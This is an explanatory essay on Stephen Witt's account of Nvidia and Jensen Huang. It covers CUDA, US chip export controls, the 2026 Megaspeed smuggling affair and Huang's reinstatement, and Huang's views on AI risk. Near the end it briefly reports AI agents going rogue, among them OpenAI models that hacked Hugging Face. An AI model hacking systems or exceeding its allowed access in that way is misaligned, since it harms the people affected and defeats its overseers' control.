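# Stephen Witt on Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the stakes of the AI chip race

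## Who is Stephen Witt, and how does he explain Nvidia's hold on AI computing?

Stephen Witt, born in 1979, is an American journalist who writes about technology for The New Yorker. His book *The Thinking Machine* (2025) is a history of the chip designer Nvidia and a biography of Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993. Developers train and run most of today's AI systems on Nvidia's chips. Huang is still its chief executive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board reinstated him in November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned.

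Witt came to the subject late. He graduated from the University of Chicago in 2001, spent years in finance, finished journalism school at Columbia in 2011 and published *How Music Got Free*, a history of the MP3 and music piracy, in 2015. He had once wanted to be a computer scientist. As an intern at Argonne National Laboratory, he applied to the AI group, which worked on symbolic logic, but was placed in a group that studied automatic differentiation, a technique for running calculus on computer code. It seemed to him so far from AI that he gave up. In Modern CTO's *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company*, a podcast interview, he says he had it backwards, because symbolic logic went nowhere and automatic differentiation underlies the way AI systems learn today. He returned to AI as a subject after ChatGPT, which he thought wrote better than he did, partly as a hedge against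 unemployment.

Witt got access to Huang by telling The New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile and telling Huang that the magazine wanted one, when neither was true. The resulting profile, Witt's *The Chosen Chip* (2023), ran in the issue of 4 December 2023. To avoid repeating other journalists' questions, he had listed every one he could find that Huang had ever been asked. Huang had granted him a single hour, but this grew into six interviews, and Witt also got access to friends, colleagues and executives. For the book he did "a couple of hundred hours of interviews", he said in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Thinking Machine* (2025), called his access "unrivaled". In December 2025 the book won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award, worth £30,000 according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025).

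A drawback of this access is that much of the story comes from Huang. Witt warned in EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, that the details of Huang's anecdotes tend to shift over time. For instance, Huang likes to say that the market for PC game graphics was worth nothing when he entered it. Witt says this is untrue and that 30 or 40 companies were chasing the same customers. *Raking in the Chips*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, repeats Huang's version. Witt's own portrait has also needed some correction. He wrote that Huang had never offered a political opinion in forty years, but *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found opinions on immigration and export restrictions. In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero*, Cellan-Jones (2026) quotes a footnote from a later edition of Witt's book, which records that Huang has since become close to President Trump.

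### What a GPU does

The main chip in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit (CPU), works through its instructions largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many small calculations at the same time. Splitting up a problem so that a chip can work this way is called parallel computing. Witt, quoted in the London Review of Books, compares the CPU to a good knife, which can make any cut but only on one vegetable at a time, and the GPU to a food processor. On EconTalk, he roughly estimates that about 3 per cent of the silicon in a classic Intel CPU is active on each tick of the clock, compared with 30 or 40 per cent in an Nvidia chip. But parallel programs are much harder to write.

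Multiplying two large tables of numbers, which mathematicians call matrices, is the kind of problem that suits the food processor. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product is a third table with a million entries. To find one entry, the schoolbook method takes a row of the first table and a column of the second, multiplies the 1,000 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The whole table therefore takes a billion multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so only the additions have to wait. A chip that did the multiplications one after another, at a billion a second, would take one second, while a chip with 5,000 units, each working at that speed, would take a five-thousandth of a second if its memory could supply the numbers fast enough.

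Neural networks consist mostly of this sort of arithmetic. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, rather than from rules that people write by hand. To run one, the computer multiplies the input by a table of those numbers, then passes the result to the next table, layer by layer. To train one, it repeats this with many examples, adjusting the numbers each time to reduce the error. Training therefore takes a great deal of compute, the field's word for processing power, and GPUs are best at supplying the kind it needs. Nobody planned this match, which arose because games need a colour for each of a million or so pixels, and a GPU can usually calculate one pixel without waiting for the result of another.

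### From video games to CUDA

Huang founded Nvidia with two engineers from Sun Microsystems, Curtis Priem and Chris Malachowsky, to make chips for three-dimensional games. The company nearly failed right away. Its first chip, the NV1, was meant to handle sound as well as graphics, but the sound rarely worked. Its second was for the games company Sega, which dropped it. Huang laid off most of his staff and, according to the Claremont Review of Books, put most of the remaining money into an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip design in software so engineers can test it without building a prototype.

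Witt estimates that this saved about six months. He says the resulting chip, the RIVA 128 of 1997, was by Huang's own admission an inferior imitation of other firms' work, but it reached the shops first and kept the company alive. Huang's team then listed the best engineer at each competitor on a whiteboard and worked out how to hire that person, a practice they called "brain extraction". By 2000, Witt says, Nvidia was more or less the only one of those 30 or 40 companies left.

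In 1999 Nvidia released the GeForce, the first chip it marketed as a GPU. Scientists soon noticed how much arithmetic the cards could do and began to hack them. Witt's best example is Ian Buck, a Stanford graduate student who chained 32 GeForce cards together to play the shooting game *Quake* across eight projectors. Buck then wondered what else the cards could do. With a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he found a way to access their parallel circuits through the shaders, small programs meant for lighting and texture. Nvidia hired him, and his work led to CUDA, the software platform it released in 2006 to let programmers use its GPUs for general computation.

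Witt's explanation centres on CUDA, which was free but ran only on Nvidia's chips. A scientist who had written a program in CUDA had to keep buying Nvidia hardware or start again. Nvidia intended this from the beginning and called it "vendor lock". Huang was motivated by fear as well as ambition. He thought that if Nvidia made only game cards, Asian manufacturers would copy them and his profit margins would vanish. He had read Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which describes how makers of cheap products for small markets overtake established firms from below, and had hired Christensen as a consultant.

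For years the plan looked like a mistake. Nvidia drew up a long list of possible users, from weather forecasters to oil prospectors, but too few became customers. Established laboratories already had supercomputers and did not want to rewrite a million lines of working code. Witt puts the plan's cost at about a billion dollars a year. Gamers complained that they were paying for somebody else's research, and by the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70 per cent, though most shares fell that year during the financial crisis. The longer record is better evidence. The stock made no overall gain between 2001 and about 2012, and activist investors bought shares to demand change.

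### AlexNet and the turn to AI

Witt says computer vision was at the bottom of Nvidia's list, and the poorest customers in computer vision were neural network researchers. The AI field had dismissed them. By Witt's count, the standard AI textbook of the time, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, devoted about 16 of its roughly 1,100 pages to neural networks. These researchers had too little standing to get time on a supercomputer, but they could afford a graphics card. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech, and Hinton began telling colleagues to buy Nvidia's cards. Nvidia took little notice and, according to *Book review*, sometimes did not answer his emails.

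Three years later Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky, working with Ilya Sutskever, trained a network in his bedroom on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each. The network, AlexNet, entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

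To show how cheap this was, Witt compares it with a Google project of the same year that needed some 16,000 processors. But the two systems were doing different jobs. Google's researchers gave their network ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube and let it find patterns, which included the face of a cat, while AlexNet learned from pictures that people had already labelled. Comparing two cards with 16,000 processors therefore doesn't show how much faster a GPU is, which would require running the same network on both kinds of hardware. AlexNet did show that a student could win the field's main contest on equipment from a games shop, and this was enough to persuade other researchers to buy the same cards.

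Witt goes too far when he says that computing power was the only thing neural networks had lacked. The London Review of Books cites algorithms and datasets as well as hardware, and AlexNet could not have learned much without those 1.2 million labels.

Nvidia shifted its focus to AI in 2013. Bryan Catanzaro, one of its researchers, proposed a library of ready-made CUDA routines for neural networks, later released as cuDNN. The software team disliked the idea, so Catanzaro appealed to Huang. Huang taught himself the subject, declared AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and made it the company's top priority. One Friday he emailed the whole staff to say that Nvidia was no longer a graphics company, and a colleague told Witt that by Monday morning it was an AI company.

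### Foresight or luck?

Witt told EconTalk that he "mostly rejected" the story that Nvidia got lucky. He argues that nobody at Nvidia could have said which branch of science would take off on GPUs, but Huang was deliberately trying to make one take off and had set things up so that whichever did would depend on his hardware. Huang's own phrase is "luck, founded by vision". Luskin (2026), in *TrendMacro conversation with Stephen Witt on Jensen Huang*, an investment researcher's summary of a talk with Witt, says that Huang and Nvidia "made their luck".

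This is a fair description of the strategy, but luck still played a part. A bet on an unspecified breakthrough succeeds only if one arrives before the shareholders lose patience, and Witt himself says that many parallel-computing ventures failed, among them the supercomputer maker Cray. When many firms make similar bets and one wins, its success will look like foresight whether or not the bet was a good one. The vision also wasn't all Huang's. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, told Witt that it took "a fair amount of convincing" to bring Huang round to parallel computing, and that CUDA too needed a business case. Witt also concedes in the WNYC Studios interview that Nvidia was surprised when AI worked so well on its chips.

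The case for skill is much stronger for 2013. AlexNet's result was public, so rival chipmakers Intel and AMD could study it as easily as Nvidia could, and Nvidia's own software team opposed acting on it. Huang overruled the team and committed the company. *Book review* is right to single out that decision, though its trillion-dollar valuation is a guess.

Witt's largest claim is that AI would be about ten years behind without Nvidia. He offers no calculation for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. AMD also sold graphics cards, often for less, but it had not spent a decade investing in software for scientists. The delay would therefore have depended on how fast AMD or another company built that software once neural networks began to win contests. Ten years seems long, since the rewards for building it would have been clear by then.

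Others explain Nvidia's success differently. In an Atlantic review summarised by The Week, James Surowiecki gives much of the credit to Silicon Valley: engineers who could change employers freely, immigrant talent, research funded by universities and the federal government, and a patient board. Buck's DARPA grant fits this explanation well. Tae Kim, a writer at Barron's, focuses on the company itself in *The Nvidia Way* (2024). According to the Claremont Review of Books, Kim is clearer on how Huang manages, including the hand-drawn whiteboard presentations, public dressings-down and very long hours. Witt is better on Huang's character and far more uneasy about what the chips are for, a subject on which Huang lost his temper with him. Kim's material helps to explain why Nvidia shipped good chips on time, year after year. Witt's account, which combines Christensen's ideas, fear and lock-in,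 is more useful for explaining why the company spent a decade on a market that barely existed.

### From two cards to the power grid

Witt's *Information Overload*, his New Yorker report of 3 November 2025, describes AI data centres, which operate on a far larger scale than Krizhevsky's two cards. Those cards together drew roughly 500 watts, less than a kettle. Witt describes the data centres as giant white boxes, "flanked by generators and fenced like a prison yard", and says they stand outside almost every American city. He calls them the new American factory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guesses in the piece that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers".

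The report adds electricity supply as a constraint, which is mostly missing from the book's story. In the history of CUDA, the scarce resource was computing power, which Nvidia sold, but it does not sell the electricity that data centres drain from the grid. A customer who cannot get a power connection has no use for more chips, however good they are.

Within that limit, Nvidia's position is extraordinary. It became the world's sixth most valuable corporation in May 2023, when it came out that ChatGPT had been trained on an Nvidia supercomputer. By March 2026 it was the most valuable, at more than $4 trillion, and Witt told EconTalk that no single stock had ever made up so large a share of the S&P 500. Its share of AI computing is less certain. *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's introduction to a podcast with Witt,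 says that 80 to 90 per cent of AI tools run on Nvidia hardware, but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated.

Witt has changed his view of how secure Nvidia's lead is. In NPR's *How Nvidia dominated the AI chip market* (March 2024), he put the lead over competitors such as Intel at "maybe five or 10 years". A year later, he explained that rival chips were either too slow or required researchers to rewrite a million lines of code. The second obstacle is shrinking because AI models can now do much of the rewriting. By May 2026, according to Luskin's summary, the most dangerous competition came from chips custom-made for particular AI tasks, a market that Nvidia had missed and Broadcom led. Nvidia also has a weakness that CUDA can't fix, according to the same summary, because it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make virtually all of its chips and has no back-up plan.

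## What has Witt said about selling AI chips to China, and how did the events of 2026 test it?

The US government restricts where Nvidia can sell the chips that TSMC makes for it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for the next three years it denied applications by default. These export controls cover chips made in Taiwan because they are made with American technology. They also cover re-exports, so a company in Singapore that bought the chips lawfully would need a licence to ship them on to China.

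The bureau scores each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can do a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI in 2022, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. The bureau closed this loophole a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new rule.

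| Date | What the US government did | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips above the limits on both score and connection speed | Lost China sales of the A100 and H100; sold the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | Dropped the test of connection speed | Lost the A800 and H800; designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for unsold stock |
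| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Could apply to sell the H20 again |
| December 2025 | President Trump announced that he would allow the H200, a stronger chip, for a 25 per cent cut | Awaited a formal rule |
| January 2026 | Began to judge applications for chips of the H200's class case by case | Could apply to sell the H200, but not its best chips |

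To qualify under the January 2026 rule, a chip must score below 21,000 and move data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800. The B200, from the next generation, scores about 36,000 and stays off limits. Nvidia also can't send China more than half the volume it sells to American customers.

### The arguments over sales

Thompson (2026), in *‘This Is an Insane Scandal’*, describes a war between "China hawks and Nvidia partisans". The hawks argue that Chinese laboratories have able researchers but fewer good chips, so every Nvidia chip they get lets them train a larger model or serve more users. They also argue that the Chinese military can use the same chips, and that nobody in Washington can check what a chip is doing once it is in a Chinese data centre.

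The case for selling chips to China rests on the lock-in that Nvidia built with CUDA. Developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will write programs that run only on them, so a ban pushes Chinese developers to write for chips made by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Huawei then gains customers, income and a library of software, and may one day compete with Nvidia in other countries. Witt made a version of this argument in the WNYC Studios interview of April 2025, when he named Huawei or some other Chinese manufacturer as Nvidia's biggest future competitor and said the ban "creates room in China for other firms to move". He had recently been in China, where he said everyone was asking how to build a Chinese Nvidia. He also thought that copying would fail, because a copy would take a year or two and Nvidia would have moved on by then.

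Both sides can use the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheaply trained model caused Nvidia to lose about $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025. Witt told WNYC that DeepSeek had used "antiquated Nvidia chips", which would suggest that controls on the newest chips achieve little. But DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the 2022 rule. They did AI arithmetic about as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the time, so DeepSeek's success is partly evidence of what the loophole in that rule allowed.

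If Chinese chips were good substitutes for Nvidia's, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia money and deprive China of little. The smuggling suggests that they are not yet, since nobody would pay smugglers for Nvidia's chips if a legal Chinese chip worked as well. Sales are also unlikely to keep China dependent for long. The Chinese government wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, just as the US was about to allow sales of the chip again. The hawks have the better case for the next few years. Over ten or twenty years, Huang's argument is harder to dismiss, because many industries have caught up with foreign rivals in a protected home market. Views on chip sales therefore depend largely on how soon people expect AI to become decisive.

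### Huang's influence in Washington

Witt's account of Huang's politics changed considerably in a year. In April 2025 he told WNYC that Huang had no politics and was the most powerful person in Silicon Valley to miss Trump's inauguration. The main political question in that interview was Taiwan, where people speak of a "silicon shield", the hope that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island from China. TSMC was building a vast factory outside Phoenix, Arizona, which Witt thought could eventually do most of Nvidia's manufacturing. He wondered what would happen to Taiwan if Nvidia no longer needed it. The move would reduce Nvidia's exposure to a war over the island, but the company would still have only one manufacturer.

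In *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, a Fortune interview, Witt told Lichtenberg (2025) that by December 2025 Huang had become "almost like Trump's Thomas Cromwell", a reference to Henry VIII's chief minister. Witt said that Huang had been forced into politics because he needed the government to exempt Taiwan from tariffs, let Nvidia sell certain chips to China and, perhaps most important, provide a steady supply of H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. He estimated that at least a third of Nvidia's employees were South Asian. In return, Trump got to be seen with a winner. Witt also compared the fear of an "AI gap" with China to the Cold War fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. A government that believes in such a gap has a reason to favour Nvidia, but also a reason to keep its chips out of China.

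Witt made his strongest claim in an interview for a CBS programme in late April 2026. The interview never aired, but Pogue (2026) published an excerpt that November in *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*. Witt said that Trump had given Huang what he wanted by lifting the "ban on sales of semiconductor equipment to China", against the wishes of the national security establishment. He added that the two men had appeared together in public seven times in a year, that Nvidia was helping to pay for Trump's White House ballroom, and that Trump listened to Huang more than to any other Silicon Valley executive.

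The claim is partly right. "Semiconductor equipment" usually means the machines that make chips, which Nvidia does not sell and which come under separate controls, but Witt's next sentences show that he meant chips. The word "lifted" is the larger error. Three months earlier, the government had begun reviewing licence applications for one class of chip case by case instead of presuming refusal, but it capped the volume and kept Nvidia's best products off limits. The concession was real, since the H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20, but Nvidia still needed a licence for every sale. Witt's view that Huang brought about the change is plausible, given Huang's access to Trump and the size of the reversal. Witt named no official who opposed the change.

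### Megaspeed

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former director of Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company. According to Forster (2026), in *Biographer Reveals Fatal Flaw Behind Trumpy Billionaire’s Fall*, the newspaper said that US intelligence discovered the relationship while investigating whether she had smuggled advanced chips into China. Forster writes that US intelligence had determined that she was spying for Beijing. Thompson says only that US officials suspect this, and that Megaspeed is suspected of redirecting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

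The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. The statement mentions 17 people charged in six other investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, but announces no charges against Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) had found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

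Megaspeed confirmed to Newsweek that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and no longer has a role there (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Singapore began its own investigation of her and the company in February 2025, over possible false declarations related to server purchases. Its government has stressed that the investigation is unrelated to espionage.

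News reports give two figures that measure different things. Forster's $4.6 billion is the value of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported. *Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder's 'cult of personality'* (Hoo, 2026) gives $7.5 billion as the reported sales value of the chips that Alice Huang is accused of smuggling to China. If both are right, the alleged sales were worth about 1.6 times the imports. The gap could come from smugglers' mark-ups over the list price, a longer period, or chips that came through other companies, but neither report explains it. The $4.6 billion also doesn't measure wrongdoing, because importing chips into Singapore was legal and the alleged offence was sending them on.

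### Resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November after 33 years as chief executive, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over for the time being. It is unclear whether he left voluntarily. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, treats his departure as a dismissal. According to Stanciuc, the board ruled out his return on 17 November, when Nvidia announced its quarterly results.

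On the evening of 22 November, Trump said he hoped the board would rehire Huang. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, reports that the president then called the board, and that Huang was back the next morning. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent that day. Berman (2026), in *The Indispensable Man*, adds that Trump sent Vice President Vance to speak to board members. The main argument was that China might recruit Huang if Nvidia did not take him back. Berman thinks this is crazy, since Nvidia is Huang's life's work.

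Nvidia said that the vote was unanimous and that the directors were now satisfied with Huang's candour. It also said that input from senior levels of the US government had left the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. That input is less reassuring than it seems, because the president was publicly asking for Huang's return. A committee of independent directors, advised by outside lawyers, is still investigating, and Huang has promised to cooperate. Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is seeking a chief compliance officer. Mowshowitz, a critic of Huang, expects the company to go back to selling as many chips as it can to China and to smugglers.

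Congress took up the matter within days. House lawmakers questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours about his relationships and the alleged smuggling, according to WBAA's *Jensen Huang's biographer weighs in on the Nvidia CEO's House testimony* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate that "regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as CNA's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges chip smuggling in public grilling at US Senate* (2026) reported. This acknowledges that smuggling happens, but is not an admission that he knew of it at Megaspeed.

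### Did Huang know?

The day after the resignation, Witt, who was in Singapore for a writers' festival, told Hoo that Jensen Huang must have understood that Alice Huang was smuggling chips. Witt argued that because China's stated policy is to lead the world in AI, Jensen Huang would have had to be "wilfully stupid" to think she had no connection with the Chinese government.

This is an inference, and Witt cited no document or witness for it. His argument, if it works, shows that Huang should have suspected a government connection, but not that he knew she was smuggling chips. Plenty of business people have ties to a government without breaking another country's export laws. Witt's wider portrait of Huang doesn't settle whether he knew. A chief executive with 60 direct reports and a hand in everything might well notice where billions of dollars' worth of chips were going. But Witt had told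 NPR the day before, in remarks that Forster quotes, that Huang doesn't really listen to anyone and had come to think himself untouchable. Someone like that could easily miss or dismiss a warning.

The government's timeline is better evidence, though it concerns the company rather than Huang himself. Someone at Nvidia knew from May 2025 that investigators were interested in Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it a month later. If Huang heard about the request, he had reason to be suspicious from then on. The board's investigation and the Justice Department would need to establish when he heard and what he knew during the earlier sales.

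### What the biographer got wrong

Witt's forecasts that week were largely wrong. He told Hoo that the next chief executive would have to come from outside, because everyone who had been close to Huang was "a little bit tainted", and he doubted that even the most loyal lieutenants would rally to Huang. In his festival speech he doubted that Huang could lead a company again or would want to. "I think his motivation might be shot after this," he said (Yusof, 2026, *Who is Jensen Huang without Nvidia?*). Ten days after that speech Huang was chief executive again, and his employees gave him a standing ovation.

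Witt already had facts suggesting that Huang would return, although even the board's position on 17 November was that he would not. Witt had said in April that nobody in Silicon Valley had more influence with Trump than Huang, and on 12 November that Huang had never groomed a successor and that it was hard to imagine him "not fighting his way to the end". Robert Armstrong combines these points in The Straits Times' *Why Nvidia had no choice but to take back Jensen Huang* (2026), arguing that a better chief executive would have left a succession plan and would still be out of a job. Witt soon changed his mind, writing in a New York Times essay of 24 November that he too would have voted to bring Huang back. In the essay, reprinted in The Straits Times as *I can see why Jensen Huang was irreplaceable* (2026), he also doubted that Nvidia would ever fully answer the remaining questions about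 its conduct.

Witt's view of Huang's character shifted more than his view of the job. In April he told Pogue that Huang "really is a family man" and that there was "no attempt to hide the real Jensen from the media". This openness was what Witt liked most about Huang. In November he told the Singapore audience that Huang liked to create personas, among them the generous boss, the tyrant and Trump's loyal minister. His first New York Times essay on the scandal, published on the day of the resignation, was harsher. Berman quotes a passage that he credits to the book, but it seems to come from the essay because it uses "Mr. Huang", the newspaper's house style. In it Witt recalls a $1,000 tip that Huang left a waitress at a Denny's restaurant, and says he came to suspect that Huang's modesty was an act he used to flatter himself. He also describes rages lasting an hour or more and executives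 who seemed truly afraid. Witt had written about the rages for years, but the book had also shown a gentler side of Huang. In July 2026 Cellan-Jones wrote that Huang comes across in the book as, deep down, "a kind man", although its footnote about Trump had destroyed Cellan-Jones's own trust in Huang.

Speaking of Huang's marriage, Witt told Hoo, "He fooled everybody, he certainly fooled me." Witt had asked about infidelity and met silence, he thinks because the people around Huang were making too much money to tell him the truth. The marriage has little to do with export controls, but the explanation applies more widely. Witt interviewed some 200 people for the book, and if most of them were rich because of Huang, or hoped to be, their agreement about him is much weaker evidence than 200 independent accounts would be. Rivals and former employees are a partial check. They helped Witt with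 the history of the chips, which can also be checked against products, dates and share prices, but they are less help with what Huang says in private to a customer or a president.

Commerce investigators started from suspicious activity, asked Nvidia for its sales records and then visited the site. A biographer can't demand records, but when his subject controls access to nearly everyone else, he can give more weight to the records that exist, such as import data and court filings. Witt's new, harsher judgment also calls for some caution. He formed it within days, while hundreds of media requests were coming in and his book was selling again, and he had no better information about Huang's dealings with Megaspeed in November than in April.

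## Why does Jensen Huang dismiss AI risk, and what does Witt make of it?

Witt and Huang began arguing about AI risk over breakfast in 2023, long before the Megaspeed affair, when Witt was reporting his New Yorker profile. AI risk is the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Witt said a video of a robot had made human obsolescence seem near. Huang replied, "I know how it works," and compared AI to a microwave oven. He said AI was only processing data and that he had never worried about it.

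That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Huang did not sign. Some economists had noted that engines put most horses out of work, and wondered whether AI might do the same to people. Huang replied that horses have few career options because they can't type. He also predicted that machines would reason within two to three years, and he was right. In a May 2026 conversation at the Milken Institute (2026), an economic think tank, he described AI that reasons, plans and uses tools.

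### The last interview

Witt writes in the magazine Air Mail that he raised AI risk in every later conversation with Huang. He once quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warning that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Huang scoffed that many researchers didn't understand why Hinton said this, and that perhaps Hinton wanted attention for his work. Huang then said that if you buy a hot dog, the machine recommends ketchup and mustard, and asked, "Is that the end of humanity?"

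Witt's final interview with Huang took place on a Friday in March 2024, after four days of presentations at Nvidia's annual conference, and Huang was exhausted. A journalist had recently asked him whether he was the new Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs, and he had replied that Oppenheimer was building a bomb and Nvidia was not. When Witt asked what new jobs AI might create, Huang began to shout. "Are calculators going to destroy math?" he asked. He said he was tired of a conversation that people had about every new technology, and that his company was not "a manifestation of Star Trek". For the next 20 minutes he questioned Witt's professionalism and his dedication to the book.

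Witt described a different trigger to WNYC Studios. He said he had shown Huang a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines might become smarter than people, and that this "made him so mad". The two accounts are probably compatible, since Huang's tirade in the Air Mail version includes an attack on Clarke's books, which would be odd if Witt had not brought Clarke up. Either way, Huang treated questions about jobs and machine intelligence as the same tired complaint, though a good answer to one may not answer the other.

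Huang did not persuade Witt, who still has what he calls "The Fear" at the end of the book, according to Startup Daily's review, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang denies he's the 'AI Oppenheimer'*. The reviewer thinks Huang is probably right that AI won't wipe out humanity, but should give the possibility more thought.

### Does knowing how AI works tell you what it will do?

Huang's argument at breakfast depends on the unstated premise that anyone who knows how a machine works also knows what it will do. This is nearly true of a microwave oven, because engineers chose what each part does, but it is not true of a neural network. Engineers choose the network's chips and training method, but not the billions of numbers that training produces.

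Suppose a company trains two copies of a network on the same chips with the same code, but rewards one for refusing to help with weapons and the other for helping. Everything Huang knows about the hardware and the training method applies equally to both, yet they respond in opposite ways when someone asks for help with a weapon. He therefore can't use that knowledge to judge whether a particular network is safe. He would have to look at what the company rewarded and then test the network, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

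Nvidia's own history supports this view, since the success of neural networks on its chips surprised the company. Even Huang, who correctly predicted when machines would begin to reason, seems not to have foreseen how quickly they would improve. The podcast No Priors lists the rapid improvement in reasoning among the surprises of 2025 that he discussed in a January 2026 episode.

Knowing the mechanism does rule out some fears. Witt grants in Air Mail that a neural network has no hormones, emotions or instinct to survive, and he thinks this is one source of Huang's confidence. Huang made a similar point in September 2026 to Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast. He described AI as software with an objective and no will of its own, according to 董静's Chinese report of the interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. But software can do harm in pursuit of an objective without wanting anything.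 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and companies have reported several other cases of agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) going rogue, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. These incidents are very far from extinction, but they show that the microwave is a bad comparison. Nvidia itself now sells software to keep agents within their limits.

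### Huang's better argument

By September 2026 Huang was making a stronger case. He told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but that safety was mainly a matter of engineering (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He told Klein that a lab that cannot control a model should not release it, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He said that Nvidia puts 80 per cent of its development effort into verification, or checking that a chip does what it should. He estimates that AI labs put about 80 per cent of theirs into new capabilities and 20 per cent into safety, and he thinks the ratio should gradually flip.

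This is a serious proposal that would demand a lot of the labs, and it is far from "never worried". But verification needs a standard to check against. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers can receive about 4.3 billion different pairs, and arithmetic gives the right answer for every one. Nobody has a list of right answers for an agent asked to repair a company's software. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports that Klein pressed Huang on this, asking what happens if labs can't judge whether their own systems are safe, whether competition stops them from slowing down, and whether AI that improves itself has left ordinary software engineering behind.

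Huang's rule about releases helps little if a lab wrongly believes its model is safe. The rule may also apply too late. An Nvidia vice-president said the company's new software could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if labs had been using it "for model evaluation early on", which suggests that the danger arose during testing, before there was a product to release.

Huang said he was baffled by companies that wanted relief from antitrust and product liability law before they would control their own pace. He has a good point about liability, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. But a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, and antitrust law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down together.

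Huang's preference for existing law has a similar limit. Hong reports that Huang said at a G20 event that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. Car makers could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people, and everyone else could fix the design. Lawsuits also come after the harm. That may be enough for fraud, hacking or faulty medical advice, but not for a disaster that leaves no one to sue or to learn from it. Huang and his critics disagree about that kind of disaster.

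### Forecasts of doom

Huang has a stronger case when he attacks estimates of the risk. Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said that it was "not grounded on science" and that the pessimists' record was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton largely agrees about the number, having told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

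But Huang has also given a number, telling CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Two months earlier, he had called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" without giving a date. He has no more data to support zero than Hinton has to support 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely that Huang is right about zero, and otherwise accepts Hinton's 10 per cent, should put the risk at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. That is high for an event of this kind, even though the calculation gives Huang's view most of the weight.

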